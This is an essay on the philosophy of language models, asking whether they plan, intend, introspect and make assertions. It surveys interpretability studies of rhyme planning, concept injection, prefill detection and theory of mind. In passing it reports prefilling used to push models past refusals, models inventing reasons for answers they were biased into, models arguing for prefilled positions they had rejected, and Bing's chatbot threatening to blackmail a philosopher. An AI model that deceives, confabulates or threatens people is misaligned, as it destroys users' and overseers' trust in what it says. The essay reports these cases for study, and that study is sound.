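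A model with a different goal could write the same reply with a different intention. Suppose its utility comes from the approval of a rater, who likes A nine times in ten and never likes B. If the rater judges only how the reply reads, guaranteeing that the user will learn the capital would not make the rater more likely to approve B, so the model intends to win approval but not to teach her. But if the rater approves *because* the user has learned something, her learning is a means to approval, and the definition counts it as intended too. Similarly, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans.

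We don't know a language model's utilities, if it has any. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version of the definition, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system acts differently. They instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but carried on when the question mentioned an apple instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

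The test is easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it turns the heating off if something else is sure to keep the room warm, and Block's string-searching machine would pass if its programmers had stored suitable replies. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits systems that adapt as a rational agent would.

The test can also give strange results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." According to the test, GPT-4 had therefore intended the user to learn how to make explosives. But it may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Either way, the extra sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make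 C-4, and we would have to look inside the model to find out what else it changed.

### One token at a time

A common objection is that language models contain no intentions. A model selects one token at a time, and at each step it computes only what might come next, so it seems unable to have an intention about how a sentence will end.

People also speak one word at a time, so writing one token at a time doesn't show that a model has no plan. The network's activations for earlier tokens remain available, and attention can bring information from them into every later step. This answers the stronger objection that a model has nowhere to keep a plan between one token and the next. A plan formed at the start of a line could guide the rest of it, and researchers can test whether networks form such plans.

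A test for planning has to be stricter than checking whether a later word can be predicted from the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable but does not plan. They set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of the later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also cause it to write earlier text that leads up to that word.

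For example, a model that is going to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" must first write "an" and not "a". Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family. The smallest always wrote "a". The one with 14 billion weights wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, and its features for accountants were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly written "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely.

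The researchers tested whether the accountant feature simply favours "an" directly, with no planning involved. When they turned it up while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of its influence passed through intermediate features, including some that favour one article over the other. Some of the smaller models computed the right answer to a sum, but the answer did not affect the verb, and they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

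### Rabbits and habits

A model that chooses an article to fit the noun after it is planning only one word ahead. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found a longer plan when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

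A poet can write such a line by improvising and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it. The researchers expected the model to improvise. They traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit" and found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

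They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which differs in both its ending and the construction leading up to it. They could also insert a word the model had not chosen. After a line about the moon's gentle light, turning up a feature for "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They tried "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the line ended with the inserted word.

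This answers the objection for at least one model. The features at the line break selected an ending and shaped the words leading up to it, as a plan should. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" also looks a little like finding another means to the same end when the first is blocked, since the new line still rhymes. But "habit" was already active as an alternative, so the model may not have had to search for one.

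The "green" lines look less like the work of somebody trying to rhyme. "Green" does not rhyme with "light", and a poet who noticed would choose another word. The model instead wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". So the feature guided the later steps, but nothing in the model reliably checked whether the planned word fit the couplet's rhyme. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

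Other researchers could not repeat this work, because Claude's weights are not public. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme and over first lines with another, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations for a single token at the end of a first line. After a first line about a bird's wing, one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

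Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the original word more often than chance, even without the line it rhymed with, so the rest of the second line must have been leading up to that word. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with only a billion weights.

Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in couplets. The Qwen-3 models often represented a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom used it to shape the words before it. One reason for the difference may be where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all 23 models by intervening at the last word of the first line, but intervening at the line break had much effect in only a few. An intervention at the last word might just change the word the model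 rhymes with. If the model processes "wing" as "night", its second line will change whether or not it plans ahead.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished between these possibilities by replacing a model's activations at one position with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a replacement at the line break made the model adopt the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In the largest Qwen and Llama models they tested, it had almost no effect, even though a probe could detect information about the rhyme there. Those models continued to use the last word of the first line. They may be looking back at "fright" before writing each word rather than choosing "night" in advance.

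Couplets also require more foresight than most writing. Ma and Rui found that in ordinary text their probes could predict the next few tokens, but by eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequency. This is weak evidence against longer plans, because the probes were tested on predicting the exact token at each position, and someone can intend to name Madrid without having decided where in the sentence to put it.

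The sentence about Spain probably requires no plan of this kind. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may have a representation of Austin by the time it has written "Texas", but it can write "is" without one. Similarly, a model would write "The capital of Spain is" whether or not it already had a representation of Madrid. So the evidence that models can plan words does not show that a model planned the sentence about Spain.

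### Text selected for its results

Pretraining favours text that resembles human writing, whereas reinforcement learning favours text that had good results when the model wrote it. A model's habit of writing "Madrid" may therefore exist partly because that answer scored well, which gives its text something like a purpose.

Selection for results does not require intention. Some orchids resemble female bees because the males they attract spread their pollen, but the orchids do not intend to deceive the bees. For a model to intend the result for which training selected its text, something in the model must represent that result and help produce the text. Reinforcement learning could encourage this because it scores whole replies, so it can favour an early word that makes a good ending possible. Maar and colleagues found that models trained further as assistants generally planned more than their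 base versions. That training usually includes more than reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell which part made the difference.

A system may learn to aim at something other than what its trainers rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game where the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the player, the program ignored it and ran to the end as before. By the behavioural test, it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did go after them. Likewise, a language model that raters reward for informing people may instead have learned to sound informative.

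Stone and Stojnić think that a chatbot's training gives it the wrong kind of aim for communication. Someone who means something wants to get a particular content across, whereas a reward model, the network that predicts raters' scores, assigns a number to a text. It may not consistently score texts that say one thing above texts that say another. It might instead give higher scores to texts that contain the word "yes". A chatbot trained to maximize those scores would respond to "Is it Madrid or Barcelona? I think it's Barcelona" with "Yes, it's Madrid."

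They also argue that choosing whatever scores best is not the same as having an intention. The woman on her way to the station has committed herself to taking the train and set other options aside. An ideal maximiser has no such commitments, because it does whatever is best at each moment. If chatbots choose their words by approximating this ideal, it is unclear whether they commit themselves to anything.

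This objection mixes up how a model is trained with how it runs. In the usual method, the reward model scores replies during training and is not used when the chatbot answers a user. The scores helped to create the chatbot's tendencies, but we have to examine the trained network to find out how those tendencies work. The "rabbit" features were active only at the line break, but they influenced the words from there to the end of the line, which is a modest kind of commitment. People would also fail a test based only on the process that shaped them. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for having surviving offspring, but when we tell someone about a train, we can still intend to inform them.

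The point about content still holds despite this reply. A model may prefer one message over another even though nothing guarantees that it does, but without that guarantee, a high score is no evidence that the model intends to inform. For evidence of that intention, we would need to find that the model kept to the same message when other wording, or another message, would have pleased the rater more. The experiments on pressure in the MASK benchmark suggest that models often don't keep to the same message in such cases.

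### Reasoning on the page

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning is deliberation, it could supply much of what the rhyme experiments only suggest. A written plan stays in the text, where every later step can draw on it. In a harder version of the banana game, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first needed the user to say "monkey", and once the user had said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana".

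That looks like choosing a means to an end, but reasoning counts as deliberation only if it helps to settle what someone does. A barrister who writes ten pages in favour of her client has not deliberated about which side to take, because she knew the conclusion before she started and looked for steps that would lead to it.

Like the barrister, language models sometimes give reasons that do not match what led to their answers. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models frequently produced reasoning to justify those answers. According to Maar and colleagues, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues shows the same for newer models trained to reason. The stated reasons can still be good reasons for the answer, so a reader cannot always detect the mismatch from the text.

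A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about its research on Claude, compares one of the mathematical examples with the rhyming couplet. In both, Claude settles on the ending first, whether a number or a word, and then finds the steps or the line that leads to it. Maar and colleagues argue similarly that reasoning of this kind is itself evidence of planning. So even when a model doesn't use its written reasoning to decide on an answer, the reasoning may still show that the model was writing towards an answer it already had.

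Stone and Stojnić doubt that written reasoning makes a chatbot any more of a communicator. They say it may make the output more coherent, but that the same reward model still determines what the system prefers. This doesn't justify their doubt if the reasoning affects the answer, because someone whose preferences never change can still form a new intention by working out that the 9.15 is the only train that arrives in time. To find out whether a model has done something similar, researchers can alter a step in its reasoning and see whether the answer changes to fit. If the answer stays the same however they alter the steps, the model did not reach it by deliberating in writing.

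### From words to readers

Even if the rhyme experiments show that a model intends to write the word "rabbit", they are not evidence of whether it intends to inform a reader. A person can plan a couplet without intending anyone else to see it.

The best evidence here for intentions about readers comes from the behavioural tests. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it advised them to take the aspirin if they were not allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to cause the user to seek help. We would also expect these answers if GPT-4 had learned what doctors usually write in each situation. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to find a representation of the user's reaction inside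 the model, change it, and see whether the advice changes too, as they did with "rabbit".

Communication in Grice's sense also requires the speaker to intend that the audience recognise the speaker's intention and respond partly because they recognise it. The banana game does not require this, and might even go better if the user never realised what GPT-4 was trying to do. Stone and Stojnić ask what such an intention could even be in a system trained with a reward model. They add that researchers still disagree about whether chatbots track people's beliefs or only respond to shallow cues in the text.

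A model that intends what it writes might at least behave differently from one that doesn't. Suppose a model can get Ana to take an umbrella either by writing "It's going to rain" or by opening the weather forecast on her screen. The forecast works even if she doesn't know that anybody put it there, but the message works only if she thinks somebody is telling her something. If we then tell the model that Ana thinks all its messages are random test text, and it still writes "It's going to rain", its choice probably didn't depend on her recognising its intention. If it opens the forecast instead, or first tries to convince her that the message is real, then perhaps it did. None of the experiments on rhymes, articles or bananas tests for this.

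## Whether a model can tell its own words from inserted ones

The quiz contestant who said "rats" when she wanted to say "cats" would probably take it back as soon as she heard herself. Our intentions lead to our words and also let us notice when the wrong ones come out. If a language model has something like an intention to write a word, it might be able to disown a word it did not intend.

Researchers can test this by writing part of the model's turn for it, which developers call prefilling. If someone prefills "Lisbon" as the answer to the question about Spain, the network processes the same token as if it had produced the word itself, and nothing in the text shows who wrote it.

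### An accident with bread

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes an experiment that Anthropic first published in 2025. It starts like this:

1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word it thinks about when it reads it.
2. The researcher prefills an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer.
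3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

The model usually says that "bread" was an accident. This alone shows little, because anyone reading the conversation could see that the word is an odd response to a crooked painting. Block's string-searching machine would do just as well if its programmers had stored an apology for every such exchange.

So Lindsey ran the test again and changed the model's activations while it processed the sentence. He first recorded its activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread," then subtracted its average activations for the same request about 100 other words. The resulting vector stands for bread, or perhaps for being about to talk about bread. He then added this vector to the activations for the sentence about the painting, a technique he calls concept injection. The text stayed the same,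 including the prefilled answer "bread" and the question after it, but the model now answered more often that it had meant to say "bread".

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words and tried the injection at different layers and strengths. He tested nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and had another model judge whether each reply disowned the word. The injection reduced denials most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine, and had a smaller effect on many of the others.

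An injection might make a model more agreeable in general, so Lindsey also injected vectors for words that did not match the prefilled one. The vector for the matching word reduced denials more. He also had the model copy out the sentence, to check that the injection had not made it misread the text. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant to say it, did not have a similar effect. So the "bread" vector makes the model more likely to claim the word only if it is injected before the word appears.

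When Opus 4.1 did claim a word as its own, it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case it confidently gave a plausible reason. For "bread", it began to explain the connection, then backed away from the explanation.

### Remembering and working it out

Suppose a woman finds a payment to a shoe shop on her bank statement and wonders whether she made it. She might remember buying the shoes. Or she might remember nothing, but reason that she never shops there, so the payment is probably fraudulent. A model could likewise decide in either of these ways whether it meant to say "bread".

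The model might use an earlier state that works like an intention. Before the answer began, the network's activations were already leading towards some word, perhaps "frame", and the model could later compare that word with the one in its turn. Injecting the vector for bread would then give the model a false record of what it had been about to write.

Alternatively, the model might estimate how likely it was to write the word. Injecting the vector would make the sentence seem related to bread, so "bread" would look like a reasonable answer, and the model would claim it as its own.

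The words were the same with and without the injection, so the experiment rules out the simplest version of the second account, in which the model works only from the text. The model's estimate could still draw on its earlier processing of those words. Lindsey thinks there is a spectrum between the two accounts, since the model could use any stage of that processing, from the bare text to an almost finished choice of word. He suggests that certain attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer, might compare the word in the reply with the one the earlier activations favoured.

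He also points out that an assistant's "intention" in this sense is just the network's prediction of its next token, which the software then turns into text. But predictions and intentions differ in direction of fit, because the appearance of a different word makes a prediction mistaken but not an intention. A model that calls "bread" an accident treats the word, rather than its prediction, as the mistake. This is only slight evidence of an intention, since the user's question suggested the word "accident" and models have learned from people how to apologise.

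Researchers could separate the two accounts by testing one vector that makes the sentence seem to be about bread without making the model more likely to produce the word "bread", and another that does the reverse. If only the second made the model claim the word as its own, the claim would depend on something like a plan. If the first worked just as well, the claim would depend on an estimate of what was likely. Lindsey's vector probably has some of both effects, because it was taken when the model had just read the word and was about to write about it.

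Another of Lindsey's experiments is some evidence against a single intention. He injected a vector in the same way but let the model answer freely, and the model tended to name the injected word. This worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but in the prefill experiment an injection there had little effect, and the best layer was just past halfway. If the same state led the model to say "bread" and later let it recognise "bread" as its own, we would expect the same injection to do both. Lindsey concludes that the model may use quite different mechanisms to report a word and to check whether the word was its own. However, the check may happen too early in the network to use anything a later layer adds.

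On either account, the model does not detect who put the word there. If a user prefilled "Madrid" as the capital of Spain, a model that had been about to write "Madrid" would presumably claim it. If an unlucky draw produced "Barcelona", the model might well disown a word that nobody had inserted. This would be understandable, since a person who typed "Barcelona" by mistake would disown it too. The experiment therefore tests whether a word matches what the model was set to write, not whether the model wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, conclude that leading models can sometimes detect tampering with their earlier turns.

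### Noticing something without knowing what

In a related test, Lindsey told the models that he could inject "thoughts" into them and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether they detected one and, if so, what it was about. When the injection was made at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed it and named the right word about 20 per cent of the time. None of the nine released models claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection.

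Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the injected word. In one failure, the model began to write that it had detected nothing, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then wrote that this was odd. It could have inferred the injection from its own output, as we can discover that we are nervous by hearing our voice shake. After Lindsey injected the word "ocean", a model wrote that it did not detect any thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

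*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated this test on two large open models with 821 words. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of its coherent replies but named the right word in at most 14 per cent. The highest figures for Llama were 32 and 13 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

The wrong guesses were not near misses. Qwen made 4,733 of them, and about three-quarters were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. The models then guess, and sometimes guess correctly because the injected vector makes them more likely to talk about that word anyway. Two further experiments support this:

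- When the researchers prefilled the injected word in the model's previous turn, where it would normally have written "Ok", this improved the naming of the word much more than the detection of the injection.
- When they stopped injecting the vector before Qwen began its reply, it named the right word much less often.

Some of the apparent detection may be a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions. With one of the settings that worked well, Qwen also wrote in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it answered yes in 16 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so the effect is probably real.

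Even given these findings, a sense that something is odd would not be enough to explain the bread experiment. The model was more likely to accept "bread" as its own word when the injected word matched the prefilled one, so some part of the process must respond to what the injected vector represents, though it need not be able to name it. We can tell that two keys have the same shape without knowing what either opens, and a network could likewise match an earlier state with a word without being able to report that state when it has no word to compare.

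### Where the ability comes from

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of open models to find out how they detect injected thoughts. In a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, they found features, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No" when someone asks whether it detects a thought. An injected vector activates other features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates. Different words activate different features, but these features suppress much the same gates. The parts of the network that matter most for detection are about 70 per cent of the way through it, while naming the word depends mostly on separate parts in later layers. This agrees with the evidence from Qwen and Llama that a model can detect an injection without being able to name the word.

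Models acquire the ability after pretraining. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. To find out which later stage produced the ability, the researchers used OLMo, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. OLMo still could not tell the two kinds of trial apart after learning from examples of good replies. It could after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. Training on replies about any one subject produced the ability to some extent, and leaving out any one subject did not remove it.

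Nobody had trained these models to detect injections, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. Users sometimes prefill a model's turn to get it to go along with a request it would otherwise refuse. Lindsey suggests, in connection with the bread experiment, that a model can resist this if it recognises words that are out of character for it, which may be relevant here. But detecting injected thoughts and detecting prefilled words seem to depend on different layers, so an explanation of one may not explain the other.

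Training also seems to hide some of the ability. When Macar's group removed the internal direction in Gemma that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Much of the time, the model had been carrying information about the injection while reporting that it noticed nothing, so a model's denial that it has an inner state is no more reliable than its claim to have one.

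### States a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, approached the matter from the other direction. They looked for the states that a model is in a position to talk about, whether or not anybody asks. To do this they measured how a small change in the activations at one layer changes the activations at the last layer:

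J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, and h_final is the vector at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average is over many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a vector from layer ℓ by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores in the usual way gives a list of words the model is disposed to say. Averaging over so many texts picks out what the activations generally dispose the model to say, rather than their effect on one particular sentence.

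When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared on this list just before the answer. After they replaced the part of the activations that stood for soccer with one for rugby, the model named rugby as the sport it had been thinking of. States of this kind account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations at any layer, but its reports about itself depend heavily on them.

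In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced its state for "Spanish" with one for "French". When they asked about the passage, the model said it was in French and gave the country's currency before the euro as the franc instead of the peseta. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore used something other than the replaced state to keep writing in Spanish.

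Similarly, a model that says "I meant to write that" might be reporting one of its states accurately and still be wrong about what produced the word. That is roughly what happened with "bread", where the model did have a state that stood for bread, but the word appeared because a researcher typed it.

Gurnee and colleagues also prefilled answers that went against the model's preferences. They found questions with no agreed answer on which Sonnet 4.5 consistently took a side, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, and prefilled the side it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" appeared strongly among the words the model was disposed to say. "BUT" was much weaker when the prefilled answer was the one the model preferred, and in the base model. Yet Sonnet 4.5 went on to argue for the rejected answer in 88 per cent of cases. When the prefilled answer was a plain factual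 mistake, or a choice that obviously did not suit the person described, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

This suggests that a model can register a conflict with an inserted answer and still write as if the answer were its own. It is less clear what the conflict is, because the method lists words without showing how they fit together. "BUT" might mark the thought that the model would not have said this, or it might equally begin an objection to expensive food.

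### People who explain choices they did not make

People also defend choices they did not make. In experiments on choice blindness, people see photographs of two faces and choose the one they find more attractive. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give them the photograph they rejected and asks why they chose it. Many do not notice the switch and explain what they like about the face in front of them. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a made-up explanation.

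Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention choice blindness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, their commentary on the work of Gurnee and colleagues. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind that work. They say people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking, and often invent explanations for the rest. They think language models may be similar, and cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

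The bread experiment differs from studies of choice blindness, in which psychologists switch the photograph but leave the person's earlier choice alone, and many people still accept the wrong face. Lindsey's models mostly rejected the wrong word until he also changed their earlier activations. By that measure the models did better than the people, although "bread" is a much more obvious substitution than one face for another. Gurnee's preference experiment is closer to the photograph studies, since the researchers changed only the answer and the model usually argued for it. But nobody asked the model whether the answer was its own, and it was continuing a reply that had already taken a side.

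Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 account. As Lederman and Mahowald describe it, people do detect that something unusual has happened in their thinking, but afterwards make up what it was. On this view, Qwen's "apple" is the kind of guess people also make.

The people with the photographs invented explanations even though they had chosen a face a moment earlier, so an invented explanation is poor evidence about whether there was an intention. This weakens a common argument against models, that because a model's explanation of why it said "bread" is plainly invented, it never had an intention to report. By the same reasoning, a convincing explanation from a model does not show that it had an intention.

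### Searle and the slip of paper

Searle could reply that a system can sort words into "mine" and "not mine" without understanding any of them. Suppose the man in the Chinese room keeps a slip of paper with the character his last calculation favoured. Someone outside puts a different character in his pile of answers and then sends in a question. Following his rules, the man compares the character in the pile with the one on the slip. He hands out one string of squiggles if they match and another if they don't. The second string is Chinese for "I didn't mean to say that", but he doesn't know that.

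This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Lindsey's experiment shows understanding. A bank's software can flag the payment to the shoe shop as probably not the customer's without understanding anything about shoes. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown understanding or consciousness. In a note, he lists Searle among the theorists who might think introspective mechanisms have no bearing on conscious experience.

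But the reply does not show that the model lacks an intention. When the contestant hears herself say "rats", a mechanism in her brain presumably compares the sound with the word she had been preparing to say. That mechanism by itself understands no more than the man with his slip, yet she still intended to say "cats". A comparison that needs no understanding can be part of how someone recognises her own mistakes. Whether it plays that part in a given system depends on what else the system contains, and Searle's argument about programs does not settle that.

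The model also differs from the bank's software, which compares a payment with a customer's habits, because its verdict in the bread experiment depends on its own activations from just before the word appeared. If those activations would also have led it to write a word of its own, they would do two of the jobs of an intention, producing the word and providing a standard for checking it. The experiments on rhyme show that activations for planned words do the first job in some models, and Lindsey's experiment is evidence that activations do the second. The difference between the layers leaves it uncertain whether one state does both. Researchers could test this by changing such a state before the model writes freely and checking whether the word it writes and the word it later claims as its own change together.

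## Whether a model can assert, promise or lie

A model might mean to write "Madrid" and afterwards recognise the word as its own, yet still not have told anyone anything. Similarly, an actor playing a geography teacher means to say the line "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and recognises it when he hears it. He isn't telling the audience that the line is true, so they couldn't complain that he had misinformed them if it were false.

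The actor's sentence lacks force, which is what a speaker does with a content, such as asserting it, guessing that it is true or asking whether it is. Someone who says "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the embassies are there" says the model's whole answer without claiming that Madrid is the capital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces the distinction between force and content to Gottlob Frege and sets out the terms J. L. Austin added. Saying a meaningful sentence is a locutionary act. What the speaker does in saying it, such as asserting, asking, warning or promising, is an illocutionary act, which is what philosophers usually mean by a speech act. Producing a further effect, such as convincing or frightening the hearer, is a perlocutionary act.

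Language models convince people all the time. That doesn't settle whether they assert anything, because a museum sign convinces people too.

### Three accounts of assertion

On one account, to assert something is to express a belief in it. The speaker need not hold that belief, since a lie is also an assertion. A man who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain but tells a tourist that it is Barcelona is still asserting something. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, suggest that a speaker must at least be able to believe or disbelieve the claim.

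On a second account, assertion requires a communicative intention in Grice's sense. The speaker must intend to make the hearer believe something, partly by having the hearer recognise that intention. Oral exams are a difficult case for this account, because a student who tells the examiner that Madrid is the capital of Spain seems to assert it even though she knows he already believes it.

On a third account, a speaker who asserts something commits herself to giving reasons if challenged, not contradicting herself, and withdrawing the claim if it turns out to be wrong. The liar and the student both make this commitment, which is why they can be caught out.

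| Speaker | Expresses a belief | Intends the hearer to believe it | Takes on a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher who tells a tourist "Madrid" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A liar who tells her "Barcelona" | No, though he has beliefs on the matter | Yes | Yes |
| A student who tells her examiner "Madrid" | Yes | No | Yes |
| A language model that writes "Madrid" | Probably | Unproven | Behaves as if it had |

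The belief account is the most favourable to the model, because there is fairly good evidence that a model has something like a belief about a fact as well known as this one. The account based on intentions is the least favourable, because no experiment has shown that a model intends a user to recognise its intention.

The commitment account is harder to apply. If the user objects that she thought the capital was Barcelona, the model will usually defend its answer and explain that Barcelona is the capital of Catalonia. If random sampling had produced "Barcelona" instead, the model would usually retract it when challenged. Williams and Bayne add that chatbots seem to switch between kinds of speech. The same sentence can appear in a short story, where nobody minds if it is false. But a committed speaker owes her hearer a defence or a retraction, and a chatbot might produce both without having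 any such obligation.

### Causes, minds and prayers for rain

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models cannot even have the intentions Grice described. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No system can learn what causes what from statistics alone, unless it starts with some assumptions about causes.
2. Language models learn from statistics alone and start with no such assumptions, so they have no grasp of causation.
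3. To have a theory of mind is to have a theory of what beliefs, desires and other mental states cause. So language models have no theory of mind.
4. To perform a speech act, a speaker needs intentions about the mental states of an audience, and so needs a theory of mind.
5. Therefore, language models cannot perform speech acts.

The first step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records don't think the prayers caused the rain. Long droughts led people to pray, and in that region rain also tended to follow a long drought.

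Some invented numbers show the problem. Take 100 days, half of them at the end of a drought.

| | Days | Days with prayer | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a drought | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| Other days | 50 | 10 | 10% |

On average it rains on 9 of the 50 days with prayer and on 6 of the 50 days without, so

P(rain | prayer) = 0.18 and P(rain | no prayer) = 0.12

Now suppose that a bishop makes the church pray every day. The droughts come as before, and it rains on 15 days in the hundred. Pearl writes this as

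P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.15

and the figure is the same if the bishop forbids prayer altogether. But someone who has only the record of prayers and rainfall cannot tell this world from one in which praying raises the chance of rain from 12 to 18 per cent.

Tiehen imagines that a church in Murcia handles prayer requests with a chatbot, which writes "Please God, make it rain" whenever a user mentions a drought. In Tiehen's view the chatbot isn't praying, because it has no idea that anyone might recognise what it wants and respond. He grants that its words have their usual meaning, and takes no position on whether models have intentions. His argument concerns only intentions about minds, so the rhyme experiments do not affect it.

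He also takes Pearl's view for granted, though he says that some researchers dispute it. The second step is the weakest. Unlike a table of prayers and rainfall, a model's training text includes accounts of experiments, instructions that describe what will happen if the reader does something, and arguments like the one the economists made about Murcia. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it by reading or being told. Tiehen could reply that a model learns only how the word "causes" goes with other words. He may be right, but Pearl's result doesn't show it. The result concerns what nobody can work out from correlations between events, and a sentence about a cause is more than such a correlation.

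Later training weakens the second step further. When a model writes a program and an automatic check runs it, the model's output affects the result, and training adjusts the weights according to that result. Such training is closer to the bishop's experiment than to the parish records.

Evidence on whether models can work out what other people believe bears on the third step. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that beliefs can be false will say that Sally will look in the basket. Tiehen cites Michal Kosinski's finding that by June 2023 GPT-4 did as well as six-year-olds on tests like this. Winnie Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 93 per cent of questions with six layers of mental states ("I know that you believe that I want…"), compared with 82 per cent for human adults.

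Tiehen explains these scores without attributing a theory of mind to the models. Children can't see other people's pains and beliefs, so they have to infer that these exist. But in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as available to a model as "crying", and the model can learn which words go with it.

His explanation fits the scores, but there is now other evidence. In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues examined the internal workings of Llama models as they processed stories in which two people each fill a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The models tagged each person, container and drink, and used the tags to look up what a person would believe a container held. Changing the tags changed the answer, so at least some models keep track of who has seen what. Tiehen could still say that this mechanism stores and retrieves beliefs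 but isn't a theory of what beliefs cause, because the researchers asked only what a character believed, not what he would do about it.

Tiehen also argues that a model with a theory of mind would use it all the time, to plead, bargain and deceive. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it took no steps to do so. Tiehen says that regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be far more compelling evidence than any test score.

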